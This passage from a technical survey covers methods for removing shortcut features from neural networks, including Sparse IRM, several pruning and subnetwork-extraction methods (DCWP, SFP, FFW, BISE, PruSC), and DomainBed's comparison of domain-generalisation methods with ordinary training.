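They show that using IRM in the first step does not rule this out. Their example is a linear regression with two training domains that contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples. The inputs consist of $d_{\text{inv}}$ invariant features, $d_s$ spurious features and $d_r$ features of pure noise. If

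$$d_{\text{inv}} + d_s + d_r > n_1 + n_2,$$

a model that uses all the features can reach an IRM objective of zero. With more adjustable weights than examples, it can fit every training label exactly. The loss in both domains is then zero, and so is its gradient, which IRM penalises. The ideal model, which uses only the invariant features, still has some loss because the labels contain noise. IRM therefore prefers the wrong model. If $d_s + d_r > n_1 + n_2$, the spurious and random features can do this without any invariant ones.

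Rosenfeld and colleagues objected that IRM can fail when there are too few domains, even with unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues argue that it can also fail when there are too few examples, however informative the differences between the domains are. ERM can overfit in the same way, but overfitting does more harm to IRM, which detects shortcuts by comparing how well one classifier suits each domain. That comparison becomes useless once the classifier fits every training example.

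Sparse IRM limits the number of active weights from the start. It trains the weights and the mask together to minimise the IRM objective, with the constraint that the probabilities of keeping each weight sum to at most $K$. If a gradient step pushes the sum above $K$, Sparse IRM moves the probabilities back within the limit.

For the linear example, Zhou and colleagues prove that the limit works if $K = d_{\text{inv}}$ and each domain has more than

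$$Q_1 + Q_2 \ln(d/\delta)$$

examples, where $d$ is the total number of features and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are constants. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the invariant features then have a lower objective than any other selection of at most $K$ features. Because of the logarithm, increasing the number of features from a thousand to a million adds only about $6.9\,Q_2$ to the number of examples required. A trainer would not normally know $d_{\text{inv}}$, but Zhou and colleagues report that in practice the results are not sensitive to $K$.

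The table gives their accuracies on test data where the spurious correlation is reversed. The first two columns are for a small network with 160 or 640 units per hidden layer, and the other two are for a ResNet with over ten million weights. The shortcut in Colored Object is the background colour, and in CIFARMNIST, where the task is to classify photographs, it is a handwritten digit. MRM uses the IRM objective here, and Sparse ERM has the limit on weights without the IRM penalty.

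| Method | Colored MNIST, 160 units | Colored MNIST, 640 units | Colored Object | CIFARMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.2% | 22.6% | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| Sparse ERM | 20.2% | 23.5% | 54.4% | 40.1% |
| IRM | 68.5% | 60.2% | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| MRM | 68.3% | 69.3% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Sparse IRM | 70.0% | 73.6% | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| ERM, no shortcut in the data | 72.9% | 74.5% | 87.9% | 83.7% |

On Colored MNIST, widening the network lowered IRM's accuracy by 8 points, as the theory predicts, but raised Sparse IRM's by nearly 4. With 20,000 training images instead of 50,000, IRM's drop was 27 points. Sparse IRM came within a point of a model trained without the shortcut on Colored Object, but was 20 points behind on CIFARMNIST.

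Sparsity alone helped very little. Sparse ERM beat ERM by at most 3 points in the table, and by less than 1 point in three of the four columns. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the sparsity limit works because spurious and random features outnumber invariant ones and cannot all fit within it. That explanation is incomplete, because a network needs only one colour feature to follow the shortcut. More likely, the limit prevents memorisation, which allows the IRM penalty to discourage the network from relying on colour. If so, the method still needs domains that differ in the strength of the shortcut.

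To check whether each model still encoded colour, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the model's internal features. The network was right for 89% of test images with IRM's features and 83% with MRM's, but only 50%, the same as guessing, with Sparse IRM's.

The evidence that MRM permanently discards invariant features is less direct. MRM did 14 points worse than unpruned IRM on Colored Object, which would fit the explanation, but 5 points better on CIFARMNIST. Earlier experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues also suggest that ordinary networks often keep their invariant features, at least when the spurious correlation is not perfect.

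### Why the exceptions matter

Sparse IRM needs separate training domains. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead studies masks for a single biased dataset, where only the few bias-conflicting examples provide evidence against a shortcut.

Their theory uses a linear classifier much like the one with 101 inputs. One input always equals the label, and each of $D$ spurious inputs agrees with it with probability $p > 0.5$ in training and 0.5 at test. Let $\alpha_i$ be the trained weight on spurious input $i$ divided by the weight on the invariant input. Both weights stay frozen while the mask keeps them with probabilities $\pi_{\text{sp},i}$ and $\pi_{\text{inv}}$. Park and colleagues prove that the training error is at most

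$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\left[\pi_{\text{inv}} + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_{\text{sp},i}\right]^2}{4\sum_i \alpha_i^2 + 1}\right),$$

and the test error at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi_{\text{inv}}^2}{4\sum_i \alpha_i^2 + 1}\right).$$

Keeping spurious weights lowers the first bound but not the second. Training on biased data may therefore produce a mask that keeps them, which Park and colleagues describe as an unavoidable gap. With unlimited data and training time, the $\alpha_i$ would shrink to zero and the gap would close. In practice training stops before then, as discussed earlier for statistical skew.

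A gap between two upper bounds does not by itself prove that the errors differ, since either error may be far below its bound. With ten spurious inputs, $p = 0.95$, $\alpha_i = 0.6$ and every weight kept, the bound on training error is about 1% and the bound on test error is 176%, which is uninformative since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Removing all the spurious weights would eliminate the classifier's errors but leave the test bound at 176%, so the test bound does not show that pruning helps.

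Direct counting does show it for this example. With all the weights in place, test error is 37.7% and training error is practically zero. Park and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, though their bounds do not establish it.

Their second theorem covers the remedy of reversing every spurious input in a share $\phi$ of the training examples. A spurious input then agrees with the label with probability $p(1-\phi)$, and the factor $2p - 1$ in the training bound becomes $2p(1-\phi) - 1$. This factor reaches zero at $\phi = 1 - 1/(2p)$, where the spurious inputs are uninformative and the two bounds coincide. For $p = 0.95$ this requires $\phi = 0.47$, so nearly half the data used to train the mask must go against the shortcut.

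### Contrastive weight pruning

A biased dataset contains far fewer exceptions than that, and usually nobody has labelled them. Park and colleagues' method, debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP), first finds likely exceptions and then uses them to choose the mask.

In the first stage, a separate network is trained to rely on the shortcut as much as possible. Its loss is $(1 - p_y^q)/q$, where $p_y$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^q$. With $q = 0.7$, this factor is 0.93 when the network assigns the correct label a probability of 90%, but only 0.20 when it assigns 10%, so easy examples dominate the training. The method treats the examples this network gets wrong as bias-conflicting.

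The second stage works as follows:

1. Train the main network on all the data with ERM and freeze its weights.
2. Learn a sparse mask, giving extra weight to the suspected exceptions.
3. Remove the masked weights and fine-tune the rest with the same emphasis on the exceptions.

Steps 2 and 3 also use a *contrastive* loss, which pulls together the features of bias-conflicting and bias-aligned examples of the same class. A weight that mainly transmits the background increases this loss, because it makes the features of a cow on sand differ from those of a cow on grass.

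A large network could memorise the few exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues found with Group DRO. Park and colleagues argue that mask training makes this difficult because the weights are frozen, the method draws a new random mask at every step, and the sparsity penalty reduces the network's capacity.

DCWP was tested on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST and on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where types of image corruption serve as the shortcut. The test sets contain equal numbers of examples from every group. When exceptions to the shortcut are rarest, the next best method without bias labels is DisEnt, which learns separate representations of the shortcut and the other features.

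| Dataset | Bias-conflicting training examples | ERM | MRM | DisEnt | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 62.4% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 49.2% | 56.2% |

When 99.5% of the examples were bias-aligned, DCWP beat DisEnt by 6.7 and 8.0 points. MRM stayed close to ERM throughout, whereas it had gained 19 points on Full-colored-mnist. The proportion of counterexamples probably explains part of the difference, since about 27% of the training images in Full-colored-mnist broke the link between digit and colour.

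Pruning accounts for only part of DCWP's gain. Park and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time on Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, using a weaker optimiser that lowered all the scores. The unmodified network scored 43.1%. Without pruning, fine-tuning it with more emphasis on the suspected exceptions raised this to 73.2%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 79.3%. Pruning then raised it to 88.0%, so finding and emphasising the exceptions accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. Pruning mattered more on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 47.0% for ERM, 67.9% for the method without pruning and 79.3% with it.

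DCWP tolerates some mistakes in the first stage. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples, 86% of the examples the first stage flagged were truly bias-conflicting. When Park and colleagues replaced the first-stage network with an ordinary one stopped early, that figure dropped to 20%. DCWP's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, still above DisEnt's 34.6%.

Unlike MRM, DCWP fine-tunes the surviving weights from their trained values. Park and colleagues also tried resetting them to their initial values, as the lottery ticket procedure does, and accuracy improved less. The trained weights evidently held useful information, so the method can be applied to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

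### Pruning what the easy examples use

Spurious-feature-targeted pruning (SFP), the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from the opposite end of the loss scale. It assumes that examples with the spurious feature have a *lower* loss, because they are the majority and the network fits them first. During training, SFP flags examples whose loss is below a threshold and minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{flagged}}\,[f(x)],$$

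where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $f(x)$ is the output of the network's last feature layer. The penalty weakens the channels that respond strongly to flagged examples, and SFP prunes the weakest directions.

Wang and colleagues derive the assumption from a linear approximation of training. The loss on examples without the spurious feature exceeds the loss on those with it by roughly

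$$(p_i^2 - p_o^2)(1 - \sigma),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of examples with the spurious feature, $p_o$ is the share without it, and $\sigma$ measures how similar the features of the two groups are. With shares of 70% and 30%, the first factor is 0.4. With equal shares it is zero, and the loss no longer separates the groups. In a training run they tracked, the examples with the spurious feature did have the lower loss throughout.

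The penalty does not separate the part of a flagged picture that made it easy from the rest, so when the picture shows a cow on grass, SFP weakens the response to the cow as well as to the grass. Wang and colleagues argue that the invariant features survive if $\eta$ is less than twice the current error in the feature layer, partly because unflagged examples continue to reinforce them. This argument too depends on the linear approximation, and on the spurious features being unrelated to whatever is new in the other examples.

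With the ERM loss, SFP scored 84.3% on Full-colored-mnist, 61.0% on Colored-object and 28.4% on Scene-object, which is 3.3, 0.4 and 1.7 points higher than MRM. With the REx loss, SFP scored 93.4% on Full-colored-mnist, compared with 87.8% for REx alone and 94.0% for a network trained without the shortcut. On the two object datasets, the best version of SFP scored more than 7 points below a network trained without the shortcut.

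DCWP and SFP both use an example's difficulty in place of a label marking whether it follows the shortcut. Mislabelled examples can make difficulty a poor substitute. If 1% of a dataset is bias-conflicting and another 2% is mislabelled at random, a network that follows the shortcut will misclassify both kinds, so only about a third of the suspected bias-conflicting examples will be real. *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* instead searches for weights that are sensitive to the shift between distributions and leaves them out when learning invariant features.

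## Extracting a subnetwork from a trained model

The most successful masks in the previous section required retraining or fine-tuning the surviving weights. Selecting a subnetwork without changing its weights would take less computation. For a small ResNet with about 11 million weights, a mask that switches whole filters on or off has only 3,840 entries to learn. If this worked, it would also support a strong form of the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, in which an ordinarily trained network already contains a solution that ignores the shortcut, and removing the rest of the network is enough to recover it.

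### Reading the bias from the features

Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, introduced a method of this kind called Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW). It freezes a trained network and attaches an auxiliary classifier to its last features. The auxiliary classifier learns to predict the bias $b$, such as the background colour, while the mask changes to minimise

$$L(y, \hat{y}) + \gamma\, I(b;\, \hat{b}).$$

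Here $L$ is the loss on the real task, $\hat{b}$ is the auxiliary classifier's prediction, and $I$ is mutual information. This method resembles domain-adversarial training, with the bias in place of the domain, but domain-adversarial training raises the discriminator's cross-entropy instead of penalising mutual information. With two colours, a classifier that always predicted the wrong one would have a very high cross-entropy, even though its predictions would fully determine the colour. Mutual information is zero only if the predictions are independent of the colour.

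In one test, each digit had its own background colour in 99% of the training images. On images with random colours, the full network scored 88.5% and the subnetwork scored 97.8%, although the remaining weights had not changed. The auxiliary classifier's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 15.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 99.5% of the training images bias-aligned, removing about 7% of the weights raised accuracy from 20.5% to 51.6%.

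These gains depend on balanced data. In the digit experiments, FFW learned its masks from 36,000 images with random colours, enough to train a good network from scratch. Like the earlier oracle experiment, the result is therefore more useful as evidence about what the trained network contains than as a practical remedy.

Even that evidence needs some care, because a mask over individual weights can produce behaviour that the full model never had, as Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen note in *The Heuristic Core* (2024). Choosing which of half a million weights to keep is a kind of training. Two of Nahon and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. A coarser version of FFW, which can only remove whole filters, did almost as well on the digits, with 97.6%. When they applied FFW to a network that had trained for only half a pass through the data, the subnetwork did no better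 than guessing. After ten passes it reached 46.4%, so the mask evidently needs features that the network has already learned.

FFW did much worse with two shortcuts at once. In Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right halves of the background each have a colour linked to the digit. Accuracy on images where both colours were misleading rose from 7.7% to 35.9%, but average accuracy over the four combinations of helpful and misleading colours fell from 58.9% to 36.4%. The subnetwork had largely stopped using the colours but could not recognise the digits well.

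### Learning the mask from biased data

*Bias In, Bias Out?* presents Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), a successor to FFW that needs no balanced training set. FFW does poorly when its mask is learned from biased data. On the digits with a 99% correlation, a mask learned from the original training images lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 80.6%. BISE keeps FFW's frozen weights and auxiliary classifier, but it switches whole neurons or filters on or off and gives bias-conflicting examples more weight in the task loss.

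With $C$ classes, an equal number of possible biases and a share $\rho$ of bias-aligned examples, the weights are

$$r_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{C\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}.$$

For ten digits and $\rho = 0.99$, an ordinary example has weight 0.10 and an exception has weight 90, so one exception counts as much as 891 ordinary examples. The exceptions then make up 90% of the total weight, which is exactly the share they would have if the colours were random. BISE also computes the mutual information only on bias-conflicting examples. On the full training set, a network that classified every digit correctly would incur a large penalty, because the digit nearly always reveals the colour.

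The table gives accuracy on unbiased test data, except for CivilComments, where it gives worst-group accuracy. Fine-tuning updates the retained weights with the same reweighted loss.

| Dataset | Bias-aligned training examples | Full network | BISE | BISE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Biased MNIST | 99.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
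| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 99% (left), 95% (right) | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% |
| CivilComments | not fixed | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

On CelebA, accuracy rose from 76.5% to about 90% without fine-tuning and about 92% with it. Extraction alone therefore works fairly well when exceptions to the shortcut are not too rare. In the harder rows, nearly all of the improvement comes from fine-tuning the weights. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned scores are within 2 points of those of DCWP, the contrastive pruning method in the previous section, which does not require the bias-conflicting examples to be labelled.

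BISE requires a bias label for every training example, both for the weights and for the auxiliary classifier. Its CivilComments result also depends on a validation set, which was used to choose the best mask. The mask at the end of training reached only 67.9%.

On the digits at least, an ablation shows that reweighting uses the labels to much greater effect than the mutual-information penalty. The subnetwork scored 91.9% with neither, 96.0% with reweighting alone, 91.1% with the penalty alone, and 96.1% with both. The penalty, the more elaborate part of the method, led to somewhat smaller networks but contributed practically nothing to accuracy. Reweighting emphasises the exceptions, which is also how balanced last-layer retraining works.

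When bias labels are missing, a second network that relies on the shortcut can supply rough ones, as in DCWP. BISE trains this network for one pass through the data and uses its predictions as the bias labels. This gave 87.5% on CelebA, though averaged over only the three best seeds.

### Clusters in place of labels

*Out of Spuriousity* takes the missing information from the trained network's features. Its method, PruSC, relies on the observation that images sharing a spurious attribute tend to lie close together in feature space. When a standard clustering algorithm divided the CelebA features into eight clusters, 97.3% of the images matched the majority gender of their cluster, although the network had been trained only to predict hair colour.

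PruSC works as follows:

1. Cluster the features of the training images.
2. Build a smaller set, about a tenth of the data, with equal numbers from each class. Include every image whose class is rare in its cluster, such as a blond man among dark-haired men, and draw the rest evenly from the other suitable clusters.
3. Freeze the weights and learn a sparse mask on this set. A contrastive loss pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster.
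4. Fine-tune the surviving weights on the same set.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. In ISIC, a collection of skin images, nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant ones do. Tests on the missing group therefore used malignant cases with patches added. Last-layer retraining also used artificial examples of this group for training.

| Method | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
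|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| DCWP | 73.2% | 45.1% | 66.4% |
| PruSC | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 88.3% | 77.7% | 91.5% |

PruSC performs nearly as well as a method with group labels on two of the three datasets, which is impressive because PruSC uses no group labels. But the paper's conclusion that a trained network contains a subnetwork using only invariant features does not follow, because the fine-tuning in step 4 changes the weights. In an ablation on CelebA with a smaller ResNet, the subnetwork's worst-group accuracy was 43.7% before fine-tuning and 89.6% after it. The full network's was about 50%, so extraction alone slightly reduced worst-group accuracy.

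The mask still helped, since fine-tuning the full network on the same balanced set gave 78.9%, about 11 points less than PruSC. Pruning without the contrastive loss and then fine-tuning gave 41.8%, much worse than not pruning at all, perhaps because that mask had removed features that a few passes over a small dataset could not restore.

### Weights on which the domains agree

When several labelled domains are available, pruning can also use the gradients from each domain. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) keeps weights whose gradients have the same sign in every domain and tends to remove those whose gradients conflict. It uses gradient agreement to choose which trained weights to keep, whereas MLDG uses it to train the weights.

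For each weight and each pair of domains, the method records $+1$ if the two gradients have the same sign and $-1$ if they differ. The sensitivity score $S$ is minus the average over all pairs. With three domains there are three pairs and only two possible scores:

- If all three signs agree, every pair gives $+1$, so $S = -1$.
- If one domain disagrees with the other two, one pair gives $+1$ and two give $-1$. The average is $-1/3$, so $S = +1/3$.

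The score cannot reach $+1$, because at least two of any three signs must match. If the signs were random, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and the expected score would be $\tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac34\left(\tfrac13\right) = 0$.

Domain-Aware Pruning writes each weight's probability of staying in the network as $\sigma(\lambda)$, so the final mask keeps the weight if $\lambda$ is positive. It then replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda - \alpha \bar{S}$, where $\bar{S}$ is a running average of the score. For a borderline weight with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, this probability is 73% if the domains always agree and 42% if one always disagrees.

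When a trained network is at a minimum of the loss averaged over three domains, the three gradients for any weight add up to zero, so they cannot all have the same sign. Every weight with non-zero gradients then scores $+1/3$. The rule can distinguish weights only through the noise in small batches, or once pruning has moved the network away from the minimum. This may be why Sazdar and colleagues found in an ablation that the rule made almost no difference at low sparsity and helped only when they removed a large share of the weights.

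The table compares ordinary training with Domain-Aware Pruning on domains held out of training. The weights stay frozen throughout, with no fine-tuning.

| Dataset | ERM, all weights | 40% of weights removed | 80% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.7% | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
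| DomainNet | 43.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Average | 65.7% | 65.9% | 62.2% |

At 40% sparsity, average accuracy is almost unchanged, with gains of about 2 points on PACS and OfficeHome and a loss of 3 on TerraIncognita. At 80%, the pruned networks keep about 95% of ERM's average accuracy, less than the "over 98%" stated in the paper's introduction. The size of the PACS gain is also uncertain, because a second comparison in the same paper lists a different accuracy for ERM, 84.4%.

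The results show strong compression. By comparison, removing the 80% of weights with the smallest absolute values, a common way to prune, left only 46.9% accuracy on PACS and 17.8% on OfficeHome. The results are weaker evidence that pruning removes domain-specific features. The sign rule hardly matters at 40%, so the improvements there probably come from mask training in general, which gives the network up to 100,000 further steps of optimisation on the training domains. A shortcut shared by all those domains would pass the sign test anyway, as colour does in Colored MNIST.

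The pruned networks were also harder to fool with small perturbations, although they weren't trained for it. Sazdar and colleagues attacked images from the held-out PACS domains, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. Accuracy was 24.4% for the full network and 46.2% for the one with 80% of its weights removed. On OfficeHome the figures were 11.6% and 19.8%. With changes of up to 8/255, the advantage disappeared and both PACS networks scored about 4%. Sazdar and colleagues suggest that weights sensitive to the domain may also be sensitive to perturbations, but acknowledge that these are different properties.

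### When the general rule builds on the shortcut

All these methods assume that the unwanted part of a network can be separated from the part worth keeping. Bhaskar and colleagues examined this assumption in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. A model can do well on this dataset by following a shallow rule that if two sentences share most of their words, one implies the other. The HANS test set contains pairs that break this rule. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor".

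They froze the fine-tuned model and pruned whole attention heads, the components that let a transformer combine information from different words. They trained each mask to reproduce the full model's predictions with a fixed share of the heads removed. Repeating this with 12 random seeds gave 12 subnetworks at each sparsity level.

With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 points of the full model on ordinary MultiNLI examples, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely. On sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the actor ran, accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that scored 50.2% on these sentences scored only 19.5% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, where the full model scored 86.7%. With 70% of the components removed, accuracy was around 75% on MultiNLI but close to zero on nearly every kind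 of HANS example.

Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that followed only the shallow rule, and four of them mainly linked words that occurred in both sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the *heuristic core*. When they disabled three of them in the full model, accuracy on swapped sentences fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 2.9 points. These results count against the explanation that the model contains two competing subnetworks, one for the shallow rule and one for the general rule, because removing the shallow one should then help.

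The heads that recognise word order seem to depend on the heads that detect repeated words. This makes sense, since a model has to find the doctor and the president in both sentences before it can detect that they have changed places. Measurements during training are consistent with this. As the model began to generalise, the smallest subnetwork that could match its performance on HANS grew, which suggests that the model was adding to the shallow components rather than replacing them.

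The pruning results alone would not rule out a good subnetwork, because the masks were trained on ordinary examples, which did little to favour keeping the general rule. FFW with balanced data might have found a better one. The experiment with the three disabled heads is stronger evidence against a good subnetwork. It also fits Nahon and colleagues' theoretical point that removing a bias lowers accuracy if the task partly depends on the same information.

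Separability probably varies from task to task. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks, for example, scored bird and background almost independently. Bhaskar and colleagues saw similar patterns on a paraphrase task and in two other language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but urge caution about models with seven billion weights or more.

### What pruning does to rare groups

*Bias In, Bias Out?* cites several studies in which pruned networks kept nearly all their overall accuracy but did worse on under-represented groups and difficult classes. Other studies it cites found that pruning made networks more sensitive to distribution shift, which Bhaskar and colleagues also observed on HANS.

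An ordinary pruning objective can cause this because it measures average loss. If removing a weight raises the loss on CelebA's blond men (0.85% of the training images) by 0.5 and leaves every other group unaffected, the average loss rises by only about 0.004. A method that removes the weights with the least effect on average loss will therefore remove weights that matter mainly to small groups. BISE avoids this by reweighting, and PruSC avoids it by learning its mask on a more balanced set. Without a correction like these, pruning is more likely to preserve the shortcut than to remove it.

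### Large learning rates and compressible networks

Even if robust networks turn out to be easy to prune, pruning need not be what makes them robust. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that a large learning rate, which means taking large steps in gradient descent, can make a network both robust and easy to prune. They trained networks at different learning rates until each fitted its training data perfectly, then measured accuracy on unbiased test data before and after removing between 10% and 90% of the neurons.

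Larger learning rates generally improved both test accuracy and the share of it that remained after pruning, until training became unstable. For a ResNet on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, test accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% across learning rates between 0.001 and 0.25, and the average share left after pruning ranged from 25% to 77%. A transformer on CelebA showed the same pattern.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to confident mistakes. A network learns the shortcut early at any learning rate, but at a large one its scores also grow quickly. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 on bias-aligned examples and trails by 1 on bias-conflicting ones. The cross-entropy losses are then 0.31 and 1.31 respectively. If all the scores become five times larger, the losses become 0.007 and 5.01. In a batch with 2.5% bias-conflicting examples, their share of the total loss rises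 from about 10% to 95%. The large learning rate in effect reweights the data, much as BISE does deliberately, without anyone labelling the bias-conflicting examples.

Some learning rates were high enough to improve test accuracy and make the network easier to prune, but not to make its activations sparse. Barsbey and colleagues infer that sparse activations are a by-product of large learning rates, not the reason for the other two benefits. This does not contradict the gains from BISE, where only the mask changed, but it does make a correlation between sparsity and robustness across separately trained networks weak evidence for pruning. Because changing only the learning rate moved unbiased accuracy by over 20 points in the Colored MNIST experiment, Barsbey and colleagues recommend comparing any new remedy for shortcuts with ordinary training at a large learning rate.

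## How the methods compare with ordinary training in controlled tests

The learning rate is only one of the choices that can make ordinary training look better or worse than it is. In the original 2018 MLDG experiments, pooled training averaged 67.2% on PACS, 2.8 points below MLDG. Two years later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7% with pooled training alone, beating the best earlier result they list for any method, 84.5%.

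Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect four causes for the improvement in ordinary training: a larger network (the 50-layer ResNet-50), stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, for rotated digits, more training data. None of these deals specifically with differences between domains. They do not claim to have refuted the earlier methods, which might improve just as much with the same changes, so they tested every method under the same conditions.

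### One protocol for every method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first used their software, DomainBed, to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST and the five from PACS to DomainNet. DomainBed holds out each domain in turn. For each algorithm and held-out domain, it trains 20 networks, each with a random combination of settings such as the learning rate. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

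The equal search budget matters because searching alone raises the reported score. Suppose 20 versions of a method have test accuracies that vary around the same average with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will typically be about 1.9 points above that average. A researcher who reports the best of 20 versions of a new method but tries only one version of ERM will tend to find a gain of nearly 2 points, even if the new method is no better than ERM.

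Under equal conditions, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, had the highest average at 67.2%. MLDG averaged 66.8%, DANN 66.4%, its class-conditional version CDANN 66.1%, IRM 66.0% and Group DRO (with each domain as a group) 65.5%. IRM and Group DRO fell behind ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where they scored 5.5 and 7.5 points lower.

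### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

After training 20 networks, someone has to choose one. With ordinary data, the trainer would pick the network that does best on held-back examples from the distribution of interest, but in domain generalisation there are none. DomainBed compares three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** holds back a fifth of the data from each training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on these examples.
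- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains extra networks, each without one of the training domains, and scores them on the domain they missed. It picks the settings with the best average score and retrains on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the network that does best on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it only for reference, since it uses data that the trainer is not supposed to have.

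On Colored MNIST, the rule matters far more than the method.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These scores are averages over three cases, because DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn. Only one is the familiar hard case, where the reversed domain is missing from training. In the other two, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, and shape predicts the label better. ERM and IRM both scored 52% under training-domain validation, which is the average for a model that scores 10% in the hard case and about 73% in each of the others.

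The first and last rows use the same IRM training procedure, but the selection rule picks different networks. In the hard case, a network that relies on colour scores about 10 points higher than one that relies on shape on held-back images from the training domains, so training-domain validation rejects any network in which IRM has succeeded. Leave-one-domain-out validation is no better here because, with two training domains, each extra network learns from only one, where colour (or its reverse) is the best predictor.

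The problem extends beyond coloured digits. If a shortcut works in every available domain, relying on it raises any accuracy computed from those domains. So choosing a model requires an assumption about the new domain, just as training does, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

Tuning on the test domain can also make any method seem better, including ERM, which rose from 47.2% to 52.7% on TerraIncognita. A paper that tunes its own method this way but copies its ERM figure from elsewhere can report a gain of several points that nobody could obtain in practice. When both methods were tuned on the test domain, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%, but IRM's lead came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ERM.

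Training-domain validation gave the better results overall in DomainBed, but Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue for leaving domains out. They assume that the training domains are random draws from a distribution over domains. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the expected risk in a new domain is at most

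$$\hat{L}(f) + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat{L}(f)$ is the average training loss, and the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}$ measures how well the class of models can fit random noise. Two terms depend on the number of domains but not on the number of examples in each, so collecting more images from the same hospitals does not shrink them. Li and colleagues infer that the best model for a new domain is simpler than the best model for fresh data from the old domains, and that validation on the old domains will therefore choose a model that is too complex.

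The bound is far too loose to use as a guarantee. With three training domains and $\delta = 0.05$, its last term alone is 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains. The advice has some support from experiments with linear classifiers on frozen features, where complexity is easy to control. DomainBed's contrary result is also weaker than it looks, because about four-fifths of the 3.2-point drop in ERM's average with leave-one-domain-out validation came from Colored MNIST.

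### Average accuracies on PACS

Later papers often copy their baseline results from DomainBed instead of rerunning the methods. The table gives the older results that Cho and colleagues reprint, all from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The last column is the average over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita.

| Method | PACS | Four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 68.9% |
| ARM | 85.1% | 68.3% |
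| MLDG | 84.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 84.4% | 67.6% |
| DANN | 83.7% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| CDANN | 82.6% | 67.9% |

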